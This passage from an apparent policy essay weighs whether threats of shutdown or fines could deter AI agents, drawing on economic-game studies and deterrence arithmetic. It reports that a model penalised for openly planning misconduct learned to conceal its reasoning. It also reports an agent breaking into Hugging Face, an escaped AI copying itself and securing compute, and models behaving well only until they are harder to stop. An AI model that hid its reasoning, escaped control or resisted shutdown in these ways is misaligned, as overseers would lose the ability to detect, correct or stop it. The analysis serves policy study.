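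A model's motive may matter less for deterrence than its behavior. Arbel and colleagues argue that incentives work on any system that behaves as if it had goals, conscious or not. A model that imitates human fear of death might also imitate human caution. But an imitation that changes with the wording of a prompt is a poor basis for a threat, because nobody can predict what the model will do in untested situations.

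### Experiments on punishment

Economic games come closer to testing deterrence because players can avoid the penalty by behaving well. In one common game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a pot that benefits the whole group, and anyone can profit by contributing little and sharing in what others put in. Players usually contribute more when they can punish each other for contributing little.

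*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares AI agents with human players in such a game. The option to punish raised the human players' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens at every model size tested. The AI agents often punished the most generous player, so the penalties gave the others little reason to contribute.

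*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that AI players strongly preferred rewarding each other to punishing each other, while people mostly punished. The paper questions whether the models understand deterrence, but this is weaker evidence about how they respond to penalties, since a player that prefers not to punish others may still try to avoid being punished.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) provides contrary evidence. When the researchers let the model decide the size of the penalties, selfish agents took over the population by the second round. When they specified high penalties, the agents switched to cooperative strategies. The researchers had given each agent a strategy, and the agents followed it closely. The study therefore shows that models can respond to a penalty when someone specifies its size, but a government's threat would be much vaguer.

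The penalty in all these games was a loss of points, and none of the models faced removal. The results suggest that a threat would have to be explicit and aimed at the right target to work, but they are little help in estimating how a capable agent would weigh its own shutdown.

Penalties may also teach an agent to hide. Lemieux and Abouzeid find nothing resembling ordinary deterrence in the 2026 incidents, where the developers and victims bore the losses and the AI bore none. They see a closer parallel in offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model penalised for openly planning misconduct in its written reasoning learned to conceal its plans and kept misbehaving. If a threat of shutdown had the same effect and *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.3, *p* would fall to 0.09 even with only ten possible hosts. But threats work differently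 from training, since an agent can respond to a threat without being retrained.

### Lighter penalties

A lighter penalty might deter better than removal if it were more certain. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI agents and owned by humans, with their own money and computing power. A court could fine such a company when its agents broke the law. Suppose the agent loses 3 from a fine, compared with 9 from removal. The threshold rises to 0.25, but a government that fines an agent does not lose the model, so *r* might be 0.9. If the money is in the ordering state, a foreign host cannot give it back. The chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, well above the threshold.

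A fine would deter an agent only if the agent valued what it stood to lose, and few agents today own anything. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent designed to value its own money could come into conflict with the people it works for. A fine would also be less of a deterrent to an agent that had already moved its assets to a friendly country, just as shutdown is less of a deterrent to one with a copy abroad.

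### An AI outside human control

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that deterrence would make sense against a highly capable AI that had escaped human control. They think such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make threats work on people. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power. They also expect AI to make some attacks very hard to trace, which would weaken deterrence because attackers would have little fear of being caught.

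In the formula, an AI like this is its own host. Its *h* is close to 1, and *p* is close to zero whatever governments do. Its goals would survive too, since nobody would be retraining it. Thompson's model gives the same result.

The case for deterrence concerns weaker systems, which depend on chips that people control and which people have a fair chance of catching. Most of today's agents are in this position, including the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July.

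This reply implies that the threat is useful only for a limited time. A system that expects to become harder to stop may behave well only until that happens, so its good conduct under the threat is weak evidence of how it will act later. Shelter could make this happen sooner if a host gave the model more computing power and watched it less carefully than its developer had.
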